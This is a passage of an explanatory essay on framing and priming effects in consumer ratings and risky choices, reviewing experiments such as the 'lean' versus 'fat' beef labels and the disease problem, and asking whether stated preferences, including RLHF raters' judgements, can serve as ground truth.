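# Framing and priming effects on consumer judgement, and whether stated choices can serve as ground truth

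## Why framing effects threaten the use of choices as evidence of values

A framing effect is a change in what people choose, or how they rate something, when its description changes but the thing itself does not. Ground beef is a standard example. Beef that is 75% lean is also 25% fat, but Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that consumers think better of it under the "lean" label. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, had already reported that framing can reverse preferences in choices about money, some of it real, and in questions about human lives.

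These effects matter outside the laboratory because many institutions find out what people value by asking them. A food company asks shoppers to score its products, a ministry asks residents what a cleaner river is worth to them, and an AI developer asks paid workers which of two replies is better. If the answers depend on how the question is worded, these institutions may not have learned what people value. One could therefore argue that choices and ratings are unfit as a record of people's values.

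### Choices, ratings and frames

A stated choice is a person's answer to a question about which option they would take, such as a shopper ticking "brand A" on a questionnaire without buying anything. A rating is a number given to a single option, such as 6 out of 7 for flavour. A revealed preference, in economics, is a preference inferred from what someone does. For example, a customer who walks past the cheap white loaf and pays more for the rye has revealed a preference for the rye at those prices. Under the simplest formal rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, option X counts as at least as good as option Y if the person chooses X from some set that also contains Y.

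These kinds of evidence overlap. One can read a survey answer as a report on the respondent's own mind or as behaviour, since ticking a box is an action. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about seven attributes of AI answers, including factuality and safety, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The paper treats the ratings as revealed preferences, although rating an answer in a study requires no sacrifice. The stated priorities and the ratings did not fully match. The length and formatting of an answer, which the survey had not asked about, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the text measures designed to capture the seven attributes.

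*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reports that scholars use the word "frame" for a structure of knowledge in the mind, for the knowledge that a particular word evokes, and for the form of a message. Research on choice uses the word more narrowly, for one of several ways of wording or presenting the same options. "Ninety of a hundred patients survive" and "ten of a hundred patients die" are two frames for the same operation. Description invariance requires that a preference not change when the same options are described differently. A patient who would accept the operation on hearing the survival figure should also accept it on hearing the death figure.

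In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) let the chooser judge whether two descriptions are of the same options. If people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should show the same preference when they see them apart. This requirement, called invariance, is hard to give up. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) ranks the principles behind expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, by how compelling they are. Many theorists have abandoned the lowest-ranked principle, which tells a chooser to ignore any outcome that would be the same whatever she chose. Invariance ranks highest, and according to Tversky and Kahneman, every theorist accepts it and most assume it without stating it.

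In priming, unlike framing, the cue need not describe the options. Semantic priming is the faster recognition of a word after a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor". Social priming is the much larger claim that a subtle cue influences later attitudes or behaviour, not just which ideas come to mind. One such claim is that people who have just unscrambled sentences about money become less willing to help a stranger.

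A close replication repeats the original method as exactly as possible with new participants. For the money claim, that would mean using the same sentences and the same request for help. Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. If one group rates a product 5.0 out of 7 on average, another rates it 4.5 under a different label, and the standard deviation within each group is 1, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d of 0.2, the figure is about 56%.

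### What it means to treat answers as ground truth

Ground truth is the value used to check an estimate, and is not itself checked. A forecaster compares the predicted rainfall with the rain gauge and ordinarily does not ask whether the gauge is right. Treating people's answers as ground truth means using them as the gauge. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, AI developers who do this assume that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that where people disagree, pooling their answers recovers the true signal. Other fields that treat answers as ground truth make the same assumptions.

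Market researchers treat scores as evidence of what consumers value when a company has a panel score two recipes and launches the one with the higher average. The company may later discover from sales that it misjudged the recipe it launched, but it has no sales figures for the one it rejected. Stated prices are open to the same doubt. Levin and Lauriola, in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*, describe an earlier experiment in which people valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more than "20% fat" beef. Both labels describe the same beef, so a retailer who took the answers at face value would get two different prices for it.

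Governments face a harder version of the problem because they need prices for things that nobody sells. In *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, the UK Treasury tells officials to use evidence from behaviour where they can. They can estimate the value of green space from how house prices vary with the amount nearby, or the value of a free park from the time and money visitors spend to get there. But such behaviour doesn't reveal what a person would pay to preserve a marsh she will never visit. For these cases economists use contingent valuation, a survey method in which they ask people what they would pay for a hypothetical change in a public good, or what compensation they would accept. The OECD reports that there is extensive experience with the method, but that its validity is still a central debate. The Treasury warns that survey answers are often biased or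 inconsistent and may not reflect true preferences, and it allows them only where robust data on behaviour are missing. Even so, it cites the value of a quality-adjusted life year, a year of life in full health, as an example of how the British government uses stated preferences.

Purchases are framed too, since shoppers see the label when they buy beef, for example. The reversals that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981 also included choices with real money. Relying on behaviour instead of surveys therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

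In AI training, the answers come from raters, whom developers pay to compare or score a model's outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers using this method (RLHF) train a reward model on these comparisons to predict what raters prefer, then train a language model to score highly on the reward model. Lambert calls the raters' data a proxy signal, needed because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an AI model. Much of the research on giving AI systems human values treats this proxy as the values themselves. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that most do not define values and use preferences in their place. They trace this habit to revealed preference theory.

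### The argument in five premises

The case against treating answers this way runs as follows.

1. People's evaluations change between wordings that describe the same options.
2. Their evaluations also change with cues that have nothing to do with the options.
3. The change does not answer to any difference that ought to matter to the person.
4. So at least one answer misstates the person's preference, or there is no preference to state, and the answers alone do not show which.
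5. Anyone who treats the answers as ground truth therefore learns the frame along with the preference.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about what experiments find, and both require the changes in people's responses to be systematic, because occasional random errors would cancel out in a large sample. Tversky and Kahneman hold that departures from the rational model are too systematic to be random error. Premise 2 would cause more widespread problems than premise 1. A survey writer can address the effects of wording, for instance by asking the question both ways, but has less control over the effects of surroundings. If a logo in the corner of a screen can change a rating, then perhaps the previous question or the weather can too, and people always answer a questionnaire in some setting. For people who rate AI outputs, that setting includes the software they work in, and Lambert notes that researchers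 have not studied well how subtle changes in an interface affect the way people interact with a model.

Premise 3 is a judgement about reasons. Counting changed answers cannot establish it, and researchers could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about it. Tversky and Kahneman appeal to the intuition that a change of form should not change the choice if the outcomes stay the same. The word "misstates" in premise 4 depends on premise 3, because if two wordings give people different grounds for judging, both answers may be correct. Flusberg and colleagues take roughly that view, regarding framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

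Premise 4 works by elimination. Suppose Ann picks A over B under one wording and B over A under another, and agrees that both wordings describe the same two options. Either she has a single strict preference between them and one of her choices contradicts it, or she has no such preference. In the second case, she may be indifferent, or she may form a preference each time from whatever the question brings to mind. Applied to her choices while ignoring the wordings, the simple rule for revealed preference makes A at least as good as B and B at least as good as A. An economist who followed it would therefore classify her as indifferent, even if she would have paid extra both times to get the option she picked.

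Asking Ann to think again may not help either. When Kahneman and Tversky showed people that they had given conflicting answers to two versions of a problem about saving lives, they were typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, they still wanted to keep both answers and to be consistent.

Unlike Ann, each participant in many framing experiments sees only one wording, so researchers compare groups. If 70% of one group choose A, and only 40% of a similar group choose A under the other wording, then at least 30% of people would have answered differently under the other wording. But the researchers cannot identify those people, and the rest may have stable preferences.

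With premise 5 the argument turns from Ann to whoever uses her answer. Write a person's score for an option as

r = v + b + e

where v is the value that the option has for her, b is the shift that the frame produces and e is random error. Averaging over many people shrinks e towards zero and leaves b where it was, so ten thousand more respondents under the same wording yield a more precise estimate of v + b. In the beef example the values of b under the two labels differ by 8 cents a pound. The 8 cents is all that the answers give. They do not show how much "lean" raised the price and how much "fat" lowered it, since there is no answer without a label to compare them with. If the person had no preference to begin with, there is no v in the equation at all.

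When the same wording lifts two options equally, the shift b cancels out of the comparison and the ranking survives. But b remains when one brand prints its share of lean meat and a rival prints its share of fat. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a similar problem in AI training, where reward models may learn framing effects and other artefacts of the rating task instead of coherent values. An analyst with data from a single frame cannot tell whether b has affected the ranking, which is one reason to follow Kahneman and Tversky's advice and present a decision problem in more than one way before relying on the preference.

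The experiments on product labels and on gain and loss wording, which come next, test premise 1. Replications of priming studies and consumer research with money, logos and other incidental cues test premise 2. Premise 3 depends on whether supposedly equivalent wordings carry different information. Premise 4 depends on whether people have a preference before anyone asks, and then on whether economists can recover it from choices that vary with the frame. Premise 5 depends on how question wording enters a reward model during AI training and on how stable the raters' own judgements are.

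## How positive and negative labels change product ratings

Attribute framing, which describes one feature of a thing by its good or its bad side, offers the simplest test of premise 1. In a typical experiment, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe it, each participant judges one object or event on one dimension that has a good end and a bad end. For example, some participants read how much of a piece of meat is lean, and the rest read how much of it is fat. Unlike in risky-choice framing, participants don't choose between a sure thing and a gamble, so attitudes to risk don't complicate the result. If the researchers assign the labels at random, a difference between the two average ratings comes either from the label or from chance. People usually rate the object higher under the positive label. Psychologists call this a valence-consistent shift, where valence means the good or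 bad tone of a description.

### The ground beef experiment

In 1985, Irwin Levin, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, and his colleagues found that people judged a purchase of ground beef more likely when the description gave the percentage of lean instead of the percentage of fat. Shoppers who have eaten the beef know more about it than its label shows, so for *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gary Gaeth had people taste the meat.

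Levin and Gaeth gave all the tasters the same beef, but told some that it was 75% lean and others that it was 25% fat. They then asked for ratings of its taste, greasiness, quality and leanness. Coglode's *Framing*, a short summary written for designers, reports that 96 people took part and rated quality out of seven. The leanness rating is the least informative of the four, since a person who has just read "75% lean" may simply repeat it. The taste and quality ratings are more informative because neither label mentions those attributes.

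The gap in favour of the "lean" label was smaller among people who had tasted the meat. It made no difference whether they read the label before or after eating. If the label changed how the beef tasted, it should have had more effect on people who read it first. The result suggests that people combine the label with their memory of the taste when they rate the beef. With 96 people spread over several groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of order.

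### How tasting dilutes the label

Levin and Gaeth explain the smaller gap with an averaging model. In a model of this kind, a person's rating is a weighted average of everything she knows about the product:

rating = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Each s is the score a shopper would give the product based on one piece of information alone, and each w is the weight she gives that information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with a neutral opinion of ground beef (4 out of 7) and gives it a weight of 1. The label also has a weight of 1, and "lean" has a score of 6 while "fat" has a score of 2. She then tastes the beef and finds it fairly good (5). She gives the taste a weight of 2 because she trusts it twice as much as the label.

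| What she knows | "75% lean" | "25% fat" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Label and taste | (4 + 6 + 10) / 4 = 5 | (4 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 4 | 1 |

Tasting halves the gap between the two ratings because the label now makes up a quarter of the total weight instead of half. The taster's opinions of "lean" and "fat" have not changed. If she added the pieces of information together instead of averaging them, the taste would raise both ratings by the same amount and the gap would stay the same. A gap that shrinks after tasting is therefore evidence for averaging over adding.

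Levin and Gaeth specify that the experience has to be diagnostic, meaning that it tells the person something about the product's quality. A bite taken with a heavy cold would have little weight and would barely dilute the label's effect. A regular buyer's years of cooking with the same beef might have a weight of 6, which would cut the gap in the example to half a point. The gap would not disappear, because in this model a label with any weight still affects the rating.

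This complicates the equation r = v + b + e, where b is the shift that a frame produces. If people average, b depends on how much else each respondent knows, so an analyst cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Wording would affect a respondent's answers more in a survey about a marsh she has never seen than in one about the bread she buys every week.

### Why "lean" and "fat" pull in different directions

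The averaging model does not explain where the scores of 6 and 2 come from. In the associative account, a label brings to mind ideas that share its positive or negative tone. "Lean" may make a shopper think of health and good butchers, while "fat" may make her think of grease and heart disease, and she then judges the beef partly by these thoughts. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that people produced more favourable associations to buying ground beef when the description gave the percentage of lean. He suggested that these associations link the wording to the judgement. The experiment supports an effect of the label on associations, but it does not show whether the associations cause the rating or merely accompany it.

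Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) later generalised the idea in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*. They sorted framing effects into types and sought to explain them by "valence-based encoding", meaning that people take in information as good or bad from the start. The description need not contain a word as loaded as "fat". Levin and Lauriola described the same vitamin intake either by how far it was above a low level of protection or by how far it was below a high one. People rated the person's health as better when the intake was compared with the low level, even though they had to work out for themselves whether the comparison was flattering. Such results also fit a rival view, that a speaker's choice of label gives the listener real information.

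If associations drive the effect, a label should have little influence on people who don't care much about the feature. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997) tested this with chocolate in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*. Participants saw realistic packaging labelled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free" and tasted the chocolate. The label affected only the women, to whom the fat content mattered more. The women were also more likely than the men to remember the fat content and to give it as a reason for their choice. Because the study compared women with men, it is only indirect evidence about how caring about fat changes a label's effect. But it does show that an average across all customers can hide the difference between a group that responds to a label and one that doesn't.

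An American experiment on carbon charges found the same pattern among political parties. Researchers offered 337 people two airline tickets, one of which cost more because the price included a charge for carbon emissions. Half the participants read that the charge was a "carbon tax" and half that it was a "carbon offset". The rest of the explanation was identical. These are the percentages who chose the dearer ticket:

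| | "Offset" | "Tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% |

The parties hardly differed under "offset", but the word "tax" put off Republicans and independents, though not Democrats. The experiment also tested the second half of the associative chain by having participants type out their thoughts before choosing. The researchers expected people to think first of reasons for the option that sounded better, and those reasons to crowd out opposing ones. Republicans tended to begin with arguments for the cheaper ticket under "tax", while the order of thoughts did not differ reliably between parties under "offset". The order and balance of thoughts together accounted for about half the variation in choices. This is better evidence for the associative account than a list of associations alone, although people who had already decided on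 the cheaper ticket might also list its advantages first.

### How large the effect is

The average effect is smaller than the fame of the beef experiment might suggest. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. A 2005 meta-analysis of papers from 1997 to 2003 found an average d of 0.26 for attribute framing, based on 30 estimates. At that size, a random person who saw the positive label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the negative one about 57% of the time. The individual estimates ranged from −0.60 to 2.03, and in 27% of them the negative label got the better rating.

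The figure of 0.26 is not corrected for publication bias, which arises because journals tend to print studies that found an effect and researchers tend to leave the others unpublished. The analysts calculated that it would take 413 unpublished studies to overturn their finding. That makes an average of zero unlikely, but it does not establish how far below 0.26 the true average lies. *When not to accentuate the positive* (Freling, Vincent and Henard, 2014) drew on a larger set of 107 articles, but these had all been published too, so the larger set does not make up for the missing studies.

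Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food*, combined 25 articles on food published between 1987 and 2021. Positive frames improved people's attitudes to the food, but their effect on intentions to buy or eat it was close to zero. This is weak evidence that labels change what people say about food and not what they plan to do, because a quarter of the results on attitudes came from studies that used a product label and none of the results on intentions did. Many of the frames also gave people different information instead of describing one fact in two ways. For example, if one group is told about the advantages of junk food and another about its disadvantages, a difference in their answers need not violate description invariance.

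Dolgopolova and colleagues also report an I² of 98.2%, which means that an estimated 98.2% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who took part. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular label on any particular food. The search found no study that measured what people actually bought or ate.

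The best indication of how much publication bias may inflate such averages comes from outside consumer research. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants, comparing frames such as lives saved and lives lost. Among experiments that showed each person only one frame, the average d was 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a statistical correction for publication bias. They conclude that the effect is small but real. They scored results by whether people avoided risk under positive wording and sought it under negative wording, so their numbers do not transfer directly to labels on beef. If bias had inflated the 0.26 for attribute framing in the same proportion, the true figure would be about 0.11. That is only a rough guess, but it is a reason not to treat 0.26 as a conservative estimate.

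A recent pair of experiments on medicines points the other way. Spotts, Clemens and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes*, preregistered both of them, which means that they put their plans on record before collecting the data and could not quietly choose a more flattering analysis afterwards. The two experiments had 750 participants in total. In the first, 375 Americans saw a picture of an allergy medicine with a short text about clinical trials. In the positive version, 74 out of 100 people had fewer symptoms after taking it. In the negative version, 26 out of 100 had no reduction in symptoms. The medicine was either a well-known brand, such as Claritin, or a generic that the researchers had invented and packaged to look similar. Average attitudes, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows:

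| | "74 out of 100 improve" | "26 out of 100 do not" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 8.26 | 6.38 | 1.88 |
| Generic | 8.01 | 5.82 | 2.19 |

Given the reported standard deviations, these gaps correspond to a d of about 1.3 for the brand and 1.5 for the generic. Both are about four times the effect Spotts and colleagues had planned for, which was about 0.34, the average in an earlier review of attribute framing.

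One possible reason is that some participants misread the negative text. At the end of the study, Spotts and colleagues asked what percentage of people had reduced symptoms after taking the medicine, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched the percentage in the text. The negative text gave only the percentage of people the medicine did not help, 26%, so the right answer would have been 74%. If the scoring followed the description literally, more than nine in ten of the people who read the negative text said that the medicine worked for 26% of users, and they would have been rating what they took to be a much worse medicine. The description allows other readings, and the averages don't settle the matter, but a gap this wide is easier to explain if at least some people made that mistake. Misunderstanding a label is different from giving inconsistent evaluations of options known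 to be the same, but it creates a similar problem for an institution that wants to use the answers.

The medicine results also help test whether knowledge weakens a label's effect. Spotts and colleagues expected the frame to matter more for generics because people know them less well, and participants did rate the brands as more familiar, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 1.7 for the generics. But the frame moved attitudes to the generics only 0.3 points further than attitudes to the brands. That difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could well be due to chance. Knowing a medicine's name may do little to offset a statement about how often it works, whereas tasting beef gives direct evidence of whether it is good, which fits Levin and Gaeth's requirement that experience be diagnostic.

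Framing effects are not always weaker when a product is easy to judge. *Attribute framing in CSR communication* (2021) studied how companies describe their social responsibility and found that positive wording improved people's attitudes to the firm. The effect tended to be stronger when consumers could easily evaluate the firm's products. However, the wording described the company's conduct, and knowing a product well may not help a customer judge that.

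Premise 1 therefore holds for consumer goods, in that positive labels raise ratings on average. The size of the increase varies so widely between studies that no single correction could remove the effect from a company's survey data. The effect is most clearly small when people have tried the product themselves or do not care about the feature on the label.

### When a label changes the ranking

The beef experiment used only one kind of beef, so it cannot show whether a label would change which of two products shoppers prefer. Most research on attribute framing has the same limit. In principle, whether a label changes the preference depends on how large its effect is compared with the real difference between the products. A label that adds 8 cents to a pack's perceived value can reverse the order of two packs that shoppers value 5 cents apart, but not of two they value 20 cents apart.

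The medicines in Spotts and colleagues' first experiment were close together in this sense. The brand scored 0.25 points higher than the generic when both had the positive text, and 0.56 points higher when both had the negative text. The positive text raised ratings by about 2 points compared with the negative text, so the generic with the positive text scored higher (8.01) than the brand with the negative text (6.38). Each participant rated only one medicine, so this reversal is between the averages of different groups. A customer who saw both boxes might notice that the two texts report the same success rate, but *Double Attribute Frames* points out that experiments rarely show people both descriptions.

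The label on the carbon charge did change which ticket people chose. Among independents, 63% chose the more expensive ticket when the charge was called an "offset", and 37% did when it was called a "tax". The label applied to only one of the two tickets, so its effect could not cancel out.

Market researchers may tilt a comparison towards one option even when they describe every option in the same terms. *Positive framing steers shoppers to premium products*, a research report from Washington State University, describes an experiment in which people compared two vehicles, the more expensive of which had more of its battery capacity left. Some participants read how much capacity each battery had retained, and others read how much it had lost, which was 20% for the cheaper vehicle and 10% for the more expensive one. People were more likely to see the expensive vehicle as the better value when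 they read about capacity retained. Kunter Gunasti, a co-author of the research, explains that when price and quality rise together, each extra dollar feels as though it buys more. When the description gives capacity lost, the number falls as the price rises, and the same trade looks worse.

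## How gain and loss wording changes risky choices

The labels on beef and batteries described a single feature of a product. In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, and researchers describe the outcomes of both options as either gains or losses. If people switch options when only the wording changes, premise 1 holds for choices as well as ratings.

### The disease problem

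The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease with an expected death toll of 600, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved and another group of 155 read about deaths. These are the options and the percentages who chose them:

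| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | "200 people will be saved" (72%) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Losses | "400 people will die" (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two sure options have the same result, as do the two gambles. Yet the share choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower under the loss wording. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

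Each majority's choice is reasonable on its own. All four options save 200 people on average, and a cautious person may prefer saving 200 for certain to a gamble with the same average. Expected utility theory allows either that preference or the opposite one, but not both in the same person, because utility depends on what happens to the 600 people, which is the same under either wording.

### Prospect theory's explanation

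Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with their 1979 prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everyone lives, so each death is a loss.

A value function then turns the size of a gain or loss into its subjective value. The function is S-shaped, because each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula with the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

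v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Applied to the disease problem, the formula gives these values:

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Losses | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418 |

Saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. In the loss version, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is less bad than 400 certain deaths. Both preferences come entirely from the curvature, since the sure option and the gamble would tie under both wordings if the exponent were 1. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss version.

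This calculation uses the probabilities as stated. In the full theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. This makes a possible gain less attractive and a possible loss less frightening, which shifts choices in the same direction.

One weakness is that the theory predicts a single choice for each version and doesn't account for error. Kühberger points out that, taken literally, it predicts that everyone will choose the sure option in the gain version and the risky option in the loss version. About a quarter of the students in each group chose the other option.

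The same curve can lead people to choose an option that is worse for them whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman presented 150 people with two choices at the same time. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Nearly three quarters made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other people saw the two combinations added up, all chose the better one.

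People still made the mistake when small amounts of real money were at stake. Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50 and let one participant in ten play for money, and 60% still chose the worse combination. Once someone has done the addition, people can see which of their answers to give up, which they can't do in the disease problem.

### Surcharges, discounts and insurance

A reference point can also affect how shoppers respond to a price. A shop that charges more for paying by credit card than in cash can call the difference a card surcharge or a cash discount. The surcharge label treats the cash price as normal, so paying by card is a loss, while the discount label treats the card price as normal, so paying by card only means missing a gain. Tversky and Kahneman, who took the example from the economist Richard Thaler, report that credit-card industry representatives asked for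 the "discount" label. They also say that consumers are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount, but they give no figures, and the industry's request shows only that it expected the label to matter.

In insurance experiments, people could either accept a sure loss or risk a larger one. More of them accepted the sure loss when it was called an "insurance premium".

Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, then hearing that the calculator was $5 cheaper at a branch 20 minutes' drive away. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would make the trip, compared with 29% when it cost $125. The curved value function predicts a difference in this direction because, with the exponent of 0.88, taking $5 off a $15 price is worth about 30% more than taking $5 off a $125 price.

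The calculator is cheap in one version and expensive in the other, so the two versions don't quite describe the same choice. But in both, the shopper who makes the trip gives up 20 minutes to save $5 and goes home with a jacket and a calculator. The answers were hypothetical, so they are evidence of what people say they would do for $5, not of how far they actually drive.

### Replications in many countries

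The effect in the disease problem is real, though roughly half as large as Tversky and Kahneman's figures suggest. In the first "Many Labs" project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*) retested 13 well-known effects in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They removed the word "Asian" from the original description of the disease and replaced the United States with the participants' own country. Among the 6,271 people who answered the problem, the effect size was d = 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with d = 1.13 for the original result.

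The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never significantly reversed. Most samples had about a hundred people, and a true effect of 0.60 would go undetected in roughly one in seven samples of that size, so sample size is enough to explain the nonsignificant results. Klein and colleagues found almost no variation between samples beyond what chance would produce.

Reviews of the published research give similar figures. Kühberger describes a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of problems like this one, in which 63% chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. A broader meta-analysis from 2018 put the average effect of framing at 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, twice the uncorrected average for attribute framing. In a 2022 experiment, DeKay and colleagues varied the problem's subject, amounts at stake, probabilities and layout, and the wording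 still moved choices by about 26 percentage points on average.

The widest geographical test came from a survey during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, analysed answers from 102,830 people in 49 countries and found the effect in every country. They report an overall effect size of h = 0.61, where h measures the gap between two percentages on a scale close to that of d. According to *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the data, 66% of respondents chose the sure option under the gain wording and 37% under the loss wording. The gap was 41 percentage points in Australia and 19 in the Czech Republic, although the Australian figure comes from only about 300 people.

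Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, used the same survey, so their results are not a second replication. They concluded that the effect was larger than in ordinary times, and larger among people who were more stressed or more worried about the virus. Any average increase must have been small, because the percentages for the whole survey correspond to a d of about 0.62, compared with 0.60 in Many Labs. The survey reached respondents through social media, and nearly three quarters of those in Rachev and colleagues' analysis were women, so it is better evidence that the effect is widespread than of its exact size in any country.

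### Comparing "some" with "none"

Prospect theory's main rival is fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd applied to framing in 1991. It holds that people rely mostly on the gist of the options and make little use of the numbers. Under the gain wording, the gist of the sure option is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the gamble is that some will be saved or none will. Saving some is better than saving none, so people choose the sure option. Under the loss wording, they compare "some people will die" with "some will die or none will". Here the gamble adds the possibility of a better outcome, that no one dies, so people choose it.

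Both theories predict the usual result, so researchers test them against each other by leaving out part of the gamble. For example, the gain version might mention only the 1/3 chance of saving all 600 people, and the loss version only the 2/3 chance that all 600 die. Under prospect theory, this should change nothing, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to the value of a gamble, as *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) explains. Under fuzzy-trace theory, the effect should disappear, because removing the word "none" also removes the comparison that drove the choice. Most experiments of this kind have found that the effect disappears.

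### How much of the effect survives complete descriptions

The sure option in the standard problem describes the outcome for only some of the 600 people. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, and "400 people will die" omits the other 200. The gamble covers everyone under both wordings. The gain and loss versions therefore differ in which facts they state as well as in the words "saved" and "die", so the standard problem is a poor test of description invariance. A strict test must cover the same people in both versions.

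DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tried to separate the effect of gain or loss wording from the effect of which parts of each option are mentioned. A description can mention the good part of an option, the bad part or both. With two options, there are nine combinations for gains and nine for losses. They tested all 18 on 906 people online and 521 students. The framing effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on which gain and loss versions they compared. But some of it remained when the two versions mentioned the same parts, which earlier studies had given little reason to expect.

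Only 97 of these participants had seen complete descriptions of both options. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, of whom 477 saw complete descriptions. The sample resembled the US population in most respects but included too few people with little formal education. Each person answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, either all in gain wording or all in loss wording. DeKay also varied which option came first, because listing the sure option first can enlarge the framing effect.

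The percentages choosing the gamble appear below for five of the possible comparisons, with the descriptions in the terms of the original disease problem.

| Descriptions | Gains | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 24% | 48% | +24 |
| Both options complete | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Standard sure option; gamble mentions only the chance of saving nobody (gains) or of no deaths (losses) | 11% | 82% | +71 |
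| Standard sure option; gamble mentions only the chance of saving all 600 (gains) or of 600 deaths (losses) | 37% | 30% | −7 |
| "400 not saved" against a chance of saving all 600 (gains); "200 do not die" against a chance of 600 deaths (losses) | 62% | 21% | −41 |

The second row is the strict test because both versions give the outcome for all 600 people: 200 saved and 400 not saved, or 200 who do not die and 400 who do. The effect fell from 23.7 percentage points under the standard wording to 9.9, so about 42% of it remained. DeKay and Dou put the remainder at half on the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for percentages. The remaining effect is unlikely to be due to sampling error, since the loss wording raised the odds of choosing the gamble by 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to about 150%.

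DeKay's other comparisons point to a similar figure. The gain and loss versions can be matched in nine ways so that both mention the same parts. The loss wording produced more gambling in all nine, by 2 to 20 points, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Across all 18 descriptions, where the mismatches balance out, the difference was 11.5 points.

Premise 1 therefore holds under the strict test, but in a weaker form than the 1981 percentages suggest. With complete descriptions, at least one choice in ten would have changed under the other wording. The majority preference did not reverse, with 75% choosing the sure option under gains and 65% under losses, and in this sample it did not quite reverse under the standard wording either. A poll asking only which option most people prefer would have produced the same answer with both versions.

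Earlier experiments with complete descriptions typically found no effect. Most had fewer than 100 participants and could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. Many also took place outside the United States, and DeKay does not rule out that the remaining effect is partly specific to that country.

### Which theory the remaining effect favours

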